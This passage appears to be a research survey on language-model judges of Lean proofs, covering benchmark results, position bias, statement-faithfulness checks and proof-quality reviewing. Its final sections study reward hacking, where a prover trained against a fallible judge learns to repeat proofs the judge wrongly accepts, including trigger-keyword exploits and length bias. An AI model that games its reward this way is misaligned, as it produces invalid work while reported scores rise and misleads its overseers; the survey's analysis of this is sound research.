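Some of the overall scores also seem to leave out pairs. Opus's results by error type add up to 140 correct pairwise answers, which is 56.0% of 250 but 59.8% of 234. Several other commercial models' scores also fit a total of 234. The effect is much larger for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the pointwise test, where it scored 50.9% overall but averaged 11.2% across the error types. Those figures fit 28 correct answers out of 55 usable ones.

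### Python and long proofs

Much of the trained judges' pairwise score comes from the Python pairs, which a model can get right from the programming language alone. The last column shows the average for the other four kinds of pairs.

| Model | Small edits | Comments | Typical mistakes | Long proofs | Python | Without Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 52% | 50% | 60% | 72% | 52.0% |
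| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 32% | 42% | 42% | 56% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26% | 40% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 37.0% |
| Selene-1-70B (judge) | 44% | 44% | 18% | 20% | 96% | 31.5% |
| LMUnit-72B (judge) | 32% | 24% | 12% | 22% | 94% | 22.5% |
| CompassJudger-14B (judge) | 28% | 34% | 12% | 2% | 100% | 19.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B (prover) | 8% | 28% | 18% | 22% | 46% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL (prover) | 2% | 6% | 12% | 10% | 16% | 7.5% |

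Without the Python pairs, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B ties with CompassJudger-14B and beats four of the seven trained judges whose pairwise results the paper breaks down. The large gap between judges and provers therefore doesn't hold for the best prover when both proofs are in Lean.

The commercial models did surprisingly badly on Python. According to the paper's text, most commercial models and judges scored between 94% and 100%, but the best commercial result in its tables is 72% on the pairwise test and 78% on the pointwise test. Perhaps some models gave credit to a program that computes the right answer, even though the task was to prove a theorem in Lean.

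Several trained judges got almost no pairs right when the invalid proof was the longer one. CompassJudger-14B got 2% right and RISE-Judge-7B got none. Guessing would have given 25%, so these judges seem to favor longer, more elaborate proofs. A prover trained against such a judge could get higher rewards by writing longer proofs, whether or not they were valid.

Each percentage in the table comes from only 50 pairs, so the margin of error is up to 14 points. The difference between Opus's 60% on long proofs and its 46% on small edits could easily be due to chance.

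### Position bias

A judge has position bias if its choice depends on which proof comes first. The table shows how often models picked the valid proof in each order. The last column shows the share of pairs for which a model was wrong or gave no usable answer in both orders.

| Model | Valid proof first | Valid proof second | Right both times | Wrong or unusable both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
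| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 69.7% | 59.8% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 23.9% |
| Selene-1-70B | 50.0% | 60.4% | 44.4% | 34.0% |
| CompassJudger-14B | 55.6% | 38.8% | 35.2% | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 94.9% | 9.8% | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 37.2% | 34.4% | 24.4% | 52.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 10.8% | 4.8% | 0.4% | 84.8% |

When comparing two proofs, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B picked the one shown first about 93% of the time, regardless of which proof it was. If it judged a knockout tournament, it would select proofs mostly by their position in the bracket. GPT-4o had a weaker bias toward the second proof.

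If a judge always gives an answer but ignores the proofs' content, its first two figures add up to 100%, whatever its position bias. Half their sum is therefore a measure of accuracy with the bias averaged out. It comes to 77% for Opus, 55% for Selene, 52% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and 47% for CompassJudger. By this measure, the DeepSeek prover is about as good as the trained judges, and none of the three is much better than a coin toss. Its pairwise score of 9.4% is so low mainly because of position bias. (The paper's results by error type give this model an average of 23.6%, so they probably come from a different run.)

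Opus and the trained judges also fail differently. Opus was wrong in both orders for only about 5% of pairs, so when it failed, it had usually picked the valid proof in one of the two orders. CompassJudger preferred the invalid proof in both orders for up to 41% of pairs. Asking in both orders and treating a disagreement as a tie would catch most of Opus's errors, but it requires twice as many judgments and can't catch a consistent preference for invalid proofs.

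Some of the disagreement between orders may be random, because the models answered at a temperature of 1.0. Averaging several verdicts in each order, as GenRM does with its rationales, might therefore improve Opus's score.

### Does skill at proving carry over to judging?

Ulusan and colleagues conclude that skill at writing proofs doesn't carry over to judging them. They suggest that provers learn to produce valid proofs without learning to recognize invalid ones, and that finding an error may be a different skill from writing a proof. They also think that judges may learn general habits of evaluation from varied examples.

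Another possibility is that the provers can judge proofs but no longer follow instructions to do so. Developers train them intensively on one task, and every model in the benchmark received the same prompts.

The results for Goedel-Prover-V2-8B support this second explanation. Its two figures add up to 15.6%, far below the 100% expected from a judge without any skill. The model more likely gave no usable verdict in most cases, since picking the invalid proof so reliably would require distinguishing valid proofs from invalid ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model trained for ordinary mathematics and not for Lean, scored 0% on the pairwise test, and its two answers agreed for 98.4% of pairs. Missing verdicts are again the likelier explanation, although the paper interprets this result as consistently choosing the wrong proof.

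The results on the Python pairs support the same conclusion. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B got fewer than half of these pairs right, although it writes Lean far better than most models and can almost certainly tell a Python program from Lean.

Training on formal proofs can suppress other abilities. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a version of the general model Qwen3-32B trained on about 1.8 million formal-math examples. On a test of calling external tools, the general model scored 89.4% and the prover almost zero. After Chung and colleagues trained the prover on 100 examples of searching Mathlib, its score rose to 83.8%, although the test had nothing to do with Lean. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the skill from scratch, which suggests that the earlier training had suppressed it without erasing it. The ability to judge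 proofs might return just as easily, though it is a different skill from calling tools.

Other comparisons are more mixed. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about which theorem or idea would help with a proof. As training raised DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's success rate in Lean from 1.3% to 11.3%, its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 53% to 34%. But its accuracy on problems that ask for a final answer rose from 26% to 37%, so the training hadn't weakened all of its skills outside Lean. Goedel-Prover-SFT scored only 21% on the multiple-choice questions and 5% on the final-answer problems.

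In *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (2026), models answered 80 questions about how a large Lean proof fits together. Kimina-Prover 7B scored 58 out of 160 points, while Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model of similar size, scored 101. The paper warns against applying this result to provers in general.

In *Construction-Verification*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) test models on 200 problems that require them to define a solution in Lean and then prove it correct. They say provers do poorly because they have become worse at following instructions. However, the two provers solved 4% of the problems and the three general models solved 4.5% to 6%, which is at most four more problems.

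The loss can also be small. *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter Kimina prover with the general math model it came from. With suitable prompts, the prover still solved problems in ordinary language, and its accuracy was 4.9 points lower on MATH and 5.7 points lower on the 2024 AIME. FormalRewardBench didn't include Kimina or adapt its prompts to any model.

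Kong and colleagues found that, among models from 2026 judging proofs in ordinary language, skill at writing proofs correlated only weakly with overall skill at judging them (a rank correlation of 0.21) but strongly with rejecting invalid ones (0.78). The comparison covers only 31 problems, but the result weakens the case that proving and judging are generally separate skills.

FormalRewardBench therefore shows that these provers make poor judges when prompted, but not that their knowledge of Lean is useless for judging. A fairer test would compare Goedel-Prover-V2-32B and Qwen3-32B after training both on the same few hundred judging examples. If the prover did better, this would show that its skill at proving helps it judge. Milikic and colleagues showed that small models can learn to judge proofs, though on a different and probably easier set.

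### What the benchmark doesn't test

Opus wrote most of the invalid proofs that it later judged. This could have raised its scores if it recognized its own deliberate errors, or lowered them if it missed the same flaws when judging as when writing. The scores show no obvious sign of a large effect either way. Opus scored 52% on the pairs where it had only added comments to another model's proof, and between 46% and 60% on the Lean proofs it had written or altered. Repeating the test with errors from several models would show whether judging its own errors affected its scores.

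The judges also had no tools. The benchmark measures how well a model can predict, by reading a proof, whether Lean accepts it. A model that could run Lean would get almost every pair right by reporting Lean's output.

Published FormalRewardBench results seem to cover only models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are much better at mathematics, so Opus's 59.8% probably understates what current models can do.

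The nearest evidence is a small experiment in which Yuan and colleagues asked models whether strange but valid pieces of Lean code would compile. For example, Lean's library returns a default value for the first element of an empty list, so Lean accepts a proof that this element is 0. GPT-5.5 correctly predicted that the code would compile 58% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 4% of the time. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro's explanations of what the code meant earned an average of 1.91 points out of 2. It understood the code but wrongly expected Lean to reject it. Because all the code was valid, a model that accepted everything would have scored 100%, so the experiment doesn't measure how often these models accept invalid proofs.

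FormalRewardBench also doesn't test comparisons between two failed proofs, which would matter most for sparse rewards. Every pair in it contains a valid proof, which Lean could identify by itself.

Some proof searches already rely on a model to compare failed proofs. In *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026), a general model and a specialized prover each attempt a theorem. If Lean rejects both attempts, a model reads the proofs with their error messages and picks the more promising one to repair. A benchmark for this skill could label each failed proof by how often a strong prover repairs it, though the labels would depend on that prover.

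Ulusan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether a judge that scores higher on their benchmark would train a better prover. The direct test is to train copies of one prover, each with a different judge, and check whether the provers rank in the same order as their judges. Milikic and colleagues' hybrid runs come close to this test for their own benchmark. The two rankings matched, but the runs covered only three judges.

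## Judging what Lean does not check: the statement and the quality of the proof

FormalRewardBench tests models on a question that Lean can answer exactly, apart from rare failures such as the kernel bug of July 2026. Lean can't check whether a formal statement is faithful to the original mathematics, or whether a valid proof is good enough to keep. Learned judges attempt both, and only people can assess how often they are right.

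### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, includes a definition much like this one:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Suppose a Lean definition states this for all x, y and z in ℕ, Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. The statement is then false, because if x, y and z are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0. Lean still compiles the definition because it only checks that the definition is well-typed. Requiring x, y and z to be greater than 0 corrects the statement.

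Someone would eventually notice this mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. Suppose someone repairs the definition but types `x < 0` instead of `x > 0`. No natural number is less than 0, so the statement is vacuously true, and Lean will accept a one-line proof of it.

A Lean file can also prove a worthwhile theorem that isn't the one people think it proves. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems. According to Xena, in about 38 of those cases (13%) the paper's main theorem isn't even stated in the code. OpenAI never claimed that it was. One paper gives a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

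Someone who knows Lean can usually catch such mismatches by reading the statement. This is much harder when the statement depends on definitions not yet in Mathlib. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, uses more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that fit none of the regular families. Xena reports meeting nobody who claims to have checked those definitions carefully, and calls the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

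That evidence covers only some mistakes. If a faulty definition left a real sporadic group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system couldn't have proved it. But a definition loose enough to let in groups that don't belong would only make the theorem easier to prove, so a person or a model still has to read the definitions. *MechAlign* (2026) describes a tool that extracts the definitions a chosen theorem depends on, so that a reviewing model can inspect them.

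### Training a judge of statements

A generative judge of faithfulness reads the original problem and the Lean statement, writes out any mismatch it finds, and gives a verdict. *CriticLean* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained such judges on 4,000 pairs of a problem and a Lean statement, half of them with incorrect statements. Experts commented on each pair, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded their comments into longer reasoning. The most common faults in the incorrect statements were type and syntax errors, so part of this data trains the judge to find errors that Lean would report by itself.

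Some versions of the judge first learned from a larger set of 48,000 examples. It added more pairs, including correct statements that Gemini had deliberately broken by following a checklist of typical errors, and a large amount of ordinary mathematics and code. The best version skipped that stage. It used only GRPO on the 4,000 expert pairs, with the reward

r = min(r_accuracy, r_format),

where r_accuracy is 1 if the verdict matches the expert's, and r_format is 1 if the output has the right form. As with the simplest judges of proofs, the reward ignores the judge's reasons.

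The test set has 500 pairs, half of them wrong. In the table, "trained" means trained with this reward alone.

| Judge | Accuracy | Wrong statements accepted | Correct statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 85.6% | 24.8% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 87.0% | 14.4% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 45.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained | 72.0% | 16.4% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.2% | 17.2% | 4.4% |

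(The paper's own table swaps the labels of the two error rates.)

Training mainly made both models stricter, as in Mahdavi and colleagues' experiment. The better model's accuracy rose by 1.4 points, or seven pairs, but the older model became so strict that its accuracy fell. A strict judge can still be the right choice for building a dataset, where a wrong statement does more harm than a missing one. The paper's claim that its judges beat strong commercial models doesn't hold for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

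DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, another prover in the same test, also couldn't tell correct statements from wrong ones, accepting 76.4% of each.

Peng and colleagues then used a judge to screen a small model's translations of problems into Lean, and people checked the results for 50 problems. With one attempt per problem, 38% of the translations were right. This rose to 54% when the model retried until Lean compiled the statement, and to 84% when it retried until the judge also approved. The 84% probably covers only the statements that passed both checks. In a separate sample of 500 problems, the judge approved a translation for only 52.8%, even with up to 200 attempts per problem.

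This pipeline produced a public collection of 285,957 formal statements. About 70% of them come from the Art of Problem Solving website, and human reviewers found 73% of a sample from that site correct. So the judge seems to have let through many wrong statements there, although the reviewers applied a strict standard. The July 2026 version of the paper by Peng and colleagues describes a collection of more than 509,000 problems.

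### A separate reward for each critique

A translator could also use critiques while it works. In *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model writes a Lean statement, critiques it, and revises it until it finds nothing wrong. Training rewards each critique as well as the final statement, because the critiques could otherwise become empty or invented.

The final reward is 1 if Lean compiles the last statement and a judge considers it faithful. For the critique in round t, r_t is 1 if a second judge finds the critique accurate. Chen and colleagues combine these rewards by working backward from the end:

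G_t = clip(r_t + γ · G_{t+1}, 0, 1).

G_t is the amount credited to everything the model wrote in round t, and γ is a discount of at most 1. The function "clip" cuts anything above 1 down to 1. With two rounds and a discount of 0.9, the formula gives:

| Both critiques | Final statement | Credit for round 1 | Credit for round 2 | Credit for final statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Faithful | 1 | 1 | 1 |
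| Inaccurate | Faithful | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Accurate | Unfaithful | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Inaccurate | Unfaithful | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Inaccurate critiques reduce the model's reward only slightly when the final statement is faithful, but if the statement is unfaithful, the reward for the earlier rounds depends entirely on the quality of the critiques. The critique reward therefore matters most for failed attempts, and a model can learn to diagnose its errors before it can fix them. The multiplied reward in DeepSeekMath-V2 penalizes inaccurate critiques more heavily.

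Removing the critique reward did not change the share of faithful translations on miniF2F or ProofNet. On PutnamBench, a set of harder college competition problems, the share fell from 57.3% to 52.1%. Most of the method's advantage comes from rewriting, since a model trained on the same data to translate in one pass reached only 40.8% on PutnamBench.

The model Qwen3-235B graded the critiques during training and also judged which translations were faithful. Chen and colleagues therefore asked people to check the final statements on two benchmarks. People accepted 86.1% on miniF2F and 69.4% on ProofNet, while the model accepted 87.7% and 65.6%. The totals are close, but they don't measure how often people and the model agreed about the same statement. The check did not include PutnamBench, where the critique reward had its clearest effect.

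To measure the judges' accuracy, Chen and colleagues also had experts label 859 pairs, each consisting of a problem and a formal statement. The most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the experts on 85.8% of the pairs. CriticLean's 14-billion-parameter judge, which had supplied the final reward in training, agreed on 79.1%.

The experts found that 16.4% of the formal statements in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet didn't match the original problems, even though people had written both sets. Some of the problems that provers solve on these benchmarks are therefore easier or harder than the originals, or simply different.

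### How many compiling statements are faithful?

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between formal statements that compile and those that have the intended meaning. The 227 test statements come from four university textbooks. The main system is a GPT-5.2 agent that can draft a translation, search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages. Its output compiled for 87.2% of the statements.

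Two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then graded each compiling statement from 0 to 10, and a statement counted as faithful only if both gave it at least 9. By that rule, 57.7% of the agent's translations were acceptable. The rule is only as good as the two judges, so people checked it in three ways:

- One expert read 70 accepted translations and confirmed 67 of them.
- Three reviewers read all 67 rejected translations without seeing the judges' grades. By majority, they found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful.
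- The same reviewers scored 59 translations by another system, Aristotle. The rule matched their majority on 54, or 91.5%.

The judges thus reject some good translations but rarely accept a bad one. Correcting for both kinds of error gives an estimate that about 61% of the translations are faithful, which is close to 57.7%.

One rejected translation is false even though it matches the textbook almost word for word. The textbook statement is that a nonempty set of n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix to be the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies both conditions in Lean but doesn't contain the identity. Gemini gave the translation 10 out of 10, and GPT-5.2 gave it 6.

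Access to Lean's error messages increased both the number of statements the judges accepted and the number that compiled but were rejected. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 compiling statements, of which the judges accepted 45 and rejected 9. With error messages as its only tool, it produced 203, of which the judges accepted 127 and rejected 76. An agent that keeps revising a statement until it compiles can easily lose the intended meaning, as happened in *LeanSide*. Across the runs that had error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of the statements that took one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24.

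These results describe translators from before the autumn of 2026. Zhang and colleagues later tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools. GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83.3% of the statements for each model and rejected 54 compiling translations in total. Two stronger models reviewed those rejections and attributed only 4 of them to real translation errors. The number of real errors could be a little higher, because this review caught 47 of 57 errors in translations that people had labeled, and because one of the reviewers was Opus 5.5 itself. GPT-5.2 was also inconsistent in nine cases, where it gave different grades to two translations that Lean proves equivalent, and this finding doesn't depend on the reviewers.

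Simple arithmetic explains most of the change. Let e be the share of a translator's compiling statements that are unfaithful, f the share of faithful ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are deserved is

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. Then 79% of its rejections are correct for a translator that is wrong 30% of the time, but only 8% are correct for one that is wrong 1% of the time, even though the judge's error rates are the same. The share of rejections that are correct therefore always depends on the translator as well as the judge.

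### Proving that two statements agree

Lean can help check faithfulness if a trusted formal statement already exists. A program can then use Lean to look for a proof that the new statement and the trusted one imply each other, without a judge.

*SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) explains why this test accepts too much. "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational" are logically equivalent in Lean, because Mathlib contains proofs of both. To prove that the first implies the second, a prover can ignore the first and just prove the second. So a translation that states some other true theorem can pass, and the risk grows as provers get stronger.

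Their solution is to restrict the steps that may lead from one statement to the other:

- rearranging the logic without adding or losing any part of the claim;
- rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library;
- adding a variable, or filling one in;
- weakening the statement, for instance by dropping one of its conclusions.

Two statements count as equivalent if a chain of such steps leads from each to the other. Both directions are required because the last two kinds of step can lose information. For example, "if n² is even, then n is even" can be rearranged into "if n isn't even, then n² isn't even". This becomes "if n is odd, then n² is odd" by a library theorem that a number is odd exactly when it isn't even. The same steps also lead back to the original claim.

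The first of Li and colleagues' two programs searches for chains without using a language model. On 1,303 pairs of statements, it wrongly accepted no pairs and found 65.6% of the equivalent ones. An earlier tool, BEq+, wrongly accepted ten and found 61.8%. These figures depend on Li and colleagues' own corrections to the labels, which changed 102 pairs from equivalent to not equivalent. Under the original labels, their program found 51.4% and BEq+ found 48.8%.

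The second program lets a language model write the proofs and then audits them. Restrictions are clearly needed, because under two of the four prompts GPT-5.6 Sol proved both directions for 43 and 45 of the 104 pairs that weren't equivalent. The audit rejected all of those proofs. With the best prompt, it certified 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs.

The perfect record on the 104 pairs is weaker evidence than it appears. All of them were originally labeled "equivalent", and the researchers rechecked 88 of them because the search had failed and the audit hadn't certified both directions. A pair that the audit wrongly certified would have been less likely to be rechecked. The search has better support, because it also accepted none of another 100 non-equivalent pairs, half of them built to fool such tools, while BEq+ accepted 54.

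The equivalence test rejects a pair when it finds no suitable proof, so it wrongly rejects about a fifth of the equivalent pairs. Giving the search nearly nine times as much computing time gained at most three pairs. The test also compares two pieces of Lean code, so even a perfect version couldn't detect an error in the trusted statement.

*ShadowBench* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits the trusted statement into smaller consequences, called shadows. If a theorem concludes both B and C, one shadow concludes B and the other C. Lean then checks that the translated statement implies every shadow, so a translation that omits C fails. It also checks that the shadows together imply the translated statement, so a translation that adds a claim fails.

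On 178 problems at postgraduate and research level, the best system wrote Lean code that compiled for 61.8% of the problems and passed these checks for 11.2%. Across outputs from six systems, the checks agreed with experts 98.8% of the time. A panel of three commercial models with nine votes agreed with experts 78.5% of the time. A judge that rejected everything would have done better, at about 82%, because only about 18% of the outputs were faithful. Judges that do well on textbook exercises may therefore fail on research mathematics.

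### When the source is ambiguous

The trusted statement often comes from ProofNet, where Chen and colleagues found a high error rate. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these errors. A textbook exercise concerns a vector space V, but ProofNet's formal version covers only spaces over the complex numbers. The author had said earlier in the book that his results also hold over the real numbers. An equivalence test that uses ProofNet's version as its reference would accept a copy of this mistake and could reject the correct translation.

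No judge could have found the error from the exercise alone, because the exercise doesn't specify which numbers it uses. Feng and colleagues therefore give their judges the relevant earlier passages. The judge must match each phrase of the original to a piece of the Lean code and label each match as faithful or not. GPT-6 Astra was best at finding defects, but it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective statements, and in only 4.5% of those with more than one.

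They also removed the context from 146 items, which left 85 of them impossible to judge. The best model labeled only 28.2% of those 85 as undecidable, and models often gave a definite verdict that the remaining text couldn't support. A judge that can only output "faithful" or "unfaithful" can't report that there is too little context to decide.

### Whether the proof is any good

Mathlib's reviewers regularly send back valid proofs of faithful statements because they repeat existing results, use clumsy tactics, or prove a lemma in a less general form than later users will need. Caldwell (2026) asked in *ProofJudge* whether language models can do this kind of reviewing.

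The judge scores a proof from 1 to 10 on each of five qualities:

- how well it uses what the library already has;
- whether its automatic tactics suit the task;
- how clear its structure is;
- how well the author chose the statement, including its generality;
- whether it follows Mathlib's conventions.

A program combines the five marks into one score. The judge can make up to 20 tool calls to search a copy of Mathlib as it stood when the author submitted the proof. In one submission, the author had proved again a result about closed maps that Mathlib already contained. The judge found and quoted the existing result, and lowered the mark for use of the library. The version that Mathlib accepted replaces the proof with a single line that uses the existing result. A judge that only reads the proof would have to remember that result.

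For the test, Caldwell collected 218 submissions that reviewers had sent back and later accepted. The judge scores the first version and the accepted version separately, with no indication that another version exists. It succeeds if the accepted version gets the higher score.

| Judge | Prefers the accepted version | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.8% | $1.39 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.2% | $0.19 |
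| Muse Glimmer 30B | 70.2% | $0.14 |
| Inkling Small | 69.3% | $0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68.7% | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.5% | $0.03 |

All six models do clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. But when Caldwell reran the same judge on the same pairs, between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts changed. That much noise can hide a real difference between two set-ups or create a false one. One comparison was consistent with chance in one run (p = 0.34) but looked like a real effect in another (p = 0.006).

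Flips on nearly half of the pairs are about what we would expect if a model had the same 63.5% chance of preferring the accepted version of every pair. Two runs would then disagree 46% of the time, and a majority of three runs would be right about 70% of the time instead of 63.5%. With the cheapest model, three runs cost less than one run of any other judge in the table. But repetition won't fix any pairs that a model consistently misjudges.

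Two features of the test may inflate the judges' scores. Claude Sonnet 5 helped choose the pairs by looking for submissions whose first and final versions differed significantly, and then got the best score on them. Mathlib is also public, so the models may have seen the accepted versions during training.

The task is also narrow, because each pair consists of a proof and a revision of it that satisfied the reviewers. Choosing between two unrelated proofs of the same theorem could be harder, and a judge used to train a prover would have to do that all the time.

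### Human labels return

ProofJudge's only standard is Mathlib's decisions. Faithfulness labels also come from people, and they take a lot of work. Four annotators needed about eight person-months to prepare the 460 main items that Feng and colleagues use.

The human labels are also less certain than Lean's. Three people scored the Lean statement about matrices 10, 5 and 2. On Aristotle's translations, pairs of reviewers agreed in 76% to 91% of cases, so a judge that matches the majority 91.5% of the time is near the limit of what those labels can measure.

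Lean can still correct a few of the reviewers' mistakes about whether a translation is faithful. Zhang and colleagues report at least three unfaithful translations that most reviewers had accepted and Lean exposed. One had dropped the condition that a is at most b, without which the statement is false. No comparable check exists for proof quality. If a Mathlib reviewer preferred the worse of two valid proofs, Lean would accept both, and a judge that preferred the better one would be marked wrong.

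## What happens when a prover is trained against a fallible judge

A judge's accuracy is the share of proofs it judges correctly in a fixed set. A prover in training writes different proofs, and these keep changing as it learns from the judge's rewards.

### The same judge on easier and harder theorems

The combined judge built by Milikic and colleagues accepts 97.4% of valid proofs and about 18.8% of invalid ones. How far we can trust an acceptance also depends on π, the share of the prover's proofs that are valid:

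share of acceptances that are right = π · TPR / [π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR].

TPR is the share of valid proofs the judge accepts, and FPR is its false-positive rate. For 1,000 proofs, the formula gives:

| Valid proofs | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Acceptances that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 397 | 111 | 78% |
| 90 | 88 | 171 | 34% |
| 10 | 10 | 186 | 5% |

The first row has the same share of valid proofs as the whole test set, and the second row has the same share as the ProofNet part of that set. The calculation assumes the judge's error rates are the same in every row, though its rates on ProofNet alone may differ. On hard theorems, valid proofs are so rare that wrongly accepted proofs outnumber them.

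In *LeanPRM*, the judge trained on human labels accepted 79% of proofs when only 30% were correct, so at most 38% of the proofs it accepted were correct.

A prover could still learn from such a judge. In the second row, two thirds of the rewarded proofs are invalid, but a valid proof is about five times as likely to earn the reward as an invalid one. GRPO would therefore still push the prover toward valid proofs on the whole, but only if the judge's errors are random.

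### Random and systematic errors

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. It is systematic if it also depends on some property of the response, such as its format. Random errors shrink the average difference in reward between correct and incorrect responses to

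J = TPR − FPR,

which is 0.79 for the judge above and 1 for an exact checker. At 0 there is nothing to learn, and below 0 the model learns to be wrong.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error. In one study, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions, which lowers J to 0.2, reduced a Qwen model's final score on competition problems only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But a Llama model collapsed when the rewards on 30% were reversed.

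A learned judge's errors are often systematic. If a judge always outputs the most probable text, it gives the same verdict whenever it reads the same proof. Suppose it wrongly accepts a proof because it treats a nonexistent lemma as real. The prover then earns the full reward every time it repeats that proof, rather than 19% of the time.

The harm from a fallible judge depends on whether the prover can find the judge's error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this by planting errors in the rewards for arithmetic problems. When the reward wrongly accepted any response containing a certain keyword (the trigger), the model's success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under exact rewards. A different trigger left it at 64.3%. A third worked only half the time, and the model never exploited it. According to Gupta and Joshi, the loss followed the product of how much the trigger raised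 the reward and how often the model produced it before training.

A low error rate on a test set can hide a serious weakness if the prover can easily reproduce the few proofs the judge gets wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a step judge that resisted deliberate attacks but failed once a model was trained against it. They also cite a comparison in which a model learned to fool a generative judge but not a discriminative one. In Milikic and colleagues' Lean experiments, false positives rose during training for all three judges, but the judge with a generative component held up best. Neither generative nor discriminative judges seem reliably safer.

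### How accepted errors take over

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes a fixed judge that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, which it calls accepted errors. Let p be the probability that the judge accepts the prover's next proof, and q the share of accepted proofs that are invalid. The average reward is p, and the probability that the proof is valid is p(1 − q).

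Suppose that the judge accepts 40 of 100 proofs early in training, 8 of them invalid, and later accepts 50, of which 20 are invalid. The average reward has risen from 0.40 to 0.50, but the number of valid proofs has fallen from 32 to 30. Reward rises while correctness falls in this way exactly when, at some point in training,

p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p).

The left side is the loss of valid proofs as errors make up a larger share of accepted proofs, and the right side is the gain from having more proofs accepted.

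Their main proposition gives the condition for q to grow. It divides the prover's possible responses into valid proofs (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected proofs (N). For each group, s is the direction in which a small change to the prover's parameters increases the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. The share of errors grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

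The first term is positive if learning to prefer valid proofs to rejected ones also makes the prover favor accepted errors over valid proofs. It can also be negative, which holds accepted errors back. The second term is never negative and increases with q if the directions stay the same, so accepted errors become self-reinforcing once they are common.

In the simplest case, the prover chooses among three responses, one of each kind, and has a separate adjustable number for each. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the errors become more frequent if they make up more than half of what the judge accepts. In the table above, q is 0.22 in the first row and 0.66 in the second. If all the accepted errors were one repeatable response, training against the same judge would make the prover give that response less often in the first row and more often in the second.

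Real provers have no such universal threshold, because their parameters affect many responses at once. In one simulation by Moya and colleagues, the share of errors started at 0.3 and grew, while correctness first rose and then fell. When the share of errors started at 0.1, reward and correctness rose together. The theory also assumes infinitely small training steps.

They also prove that the training record alone is not enough to reliably detect errors the judge accepted. The judge's verdicts and the course of training would have been the same if every accepted proof had been valid. Finding the errors requires information about correctness from outside the judge.

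### Making acceptance harder

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defense against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. Much of the evidence for the remedies therefore comes from fixed sets of proofs.

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. When Milikic and colleagues raised the classifier's threshold in their combined judge to 0.82, the share of valid proofs it accepted fell from 97.4% to 93.7%, and the false-positive rate fell from about 19% to 15%. If 9% of proofs were valid, the share of accepted proofs that are valid would rise only from 34% to 39%.

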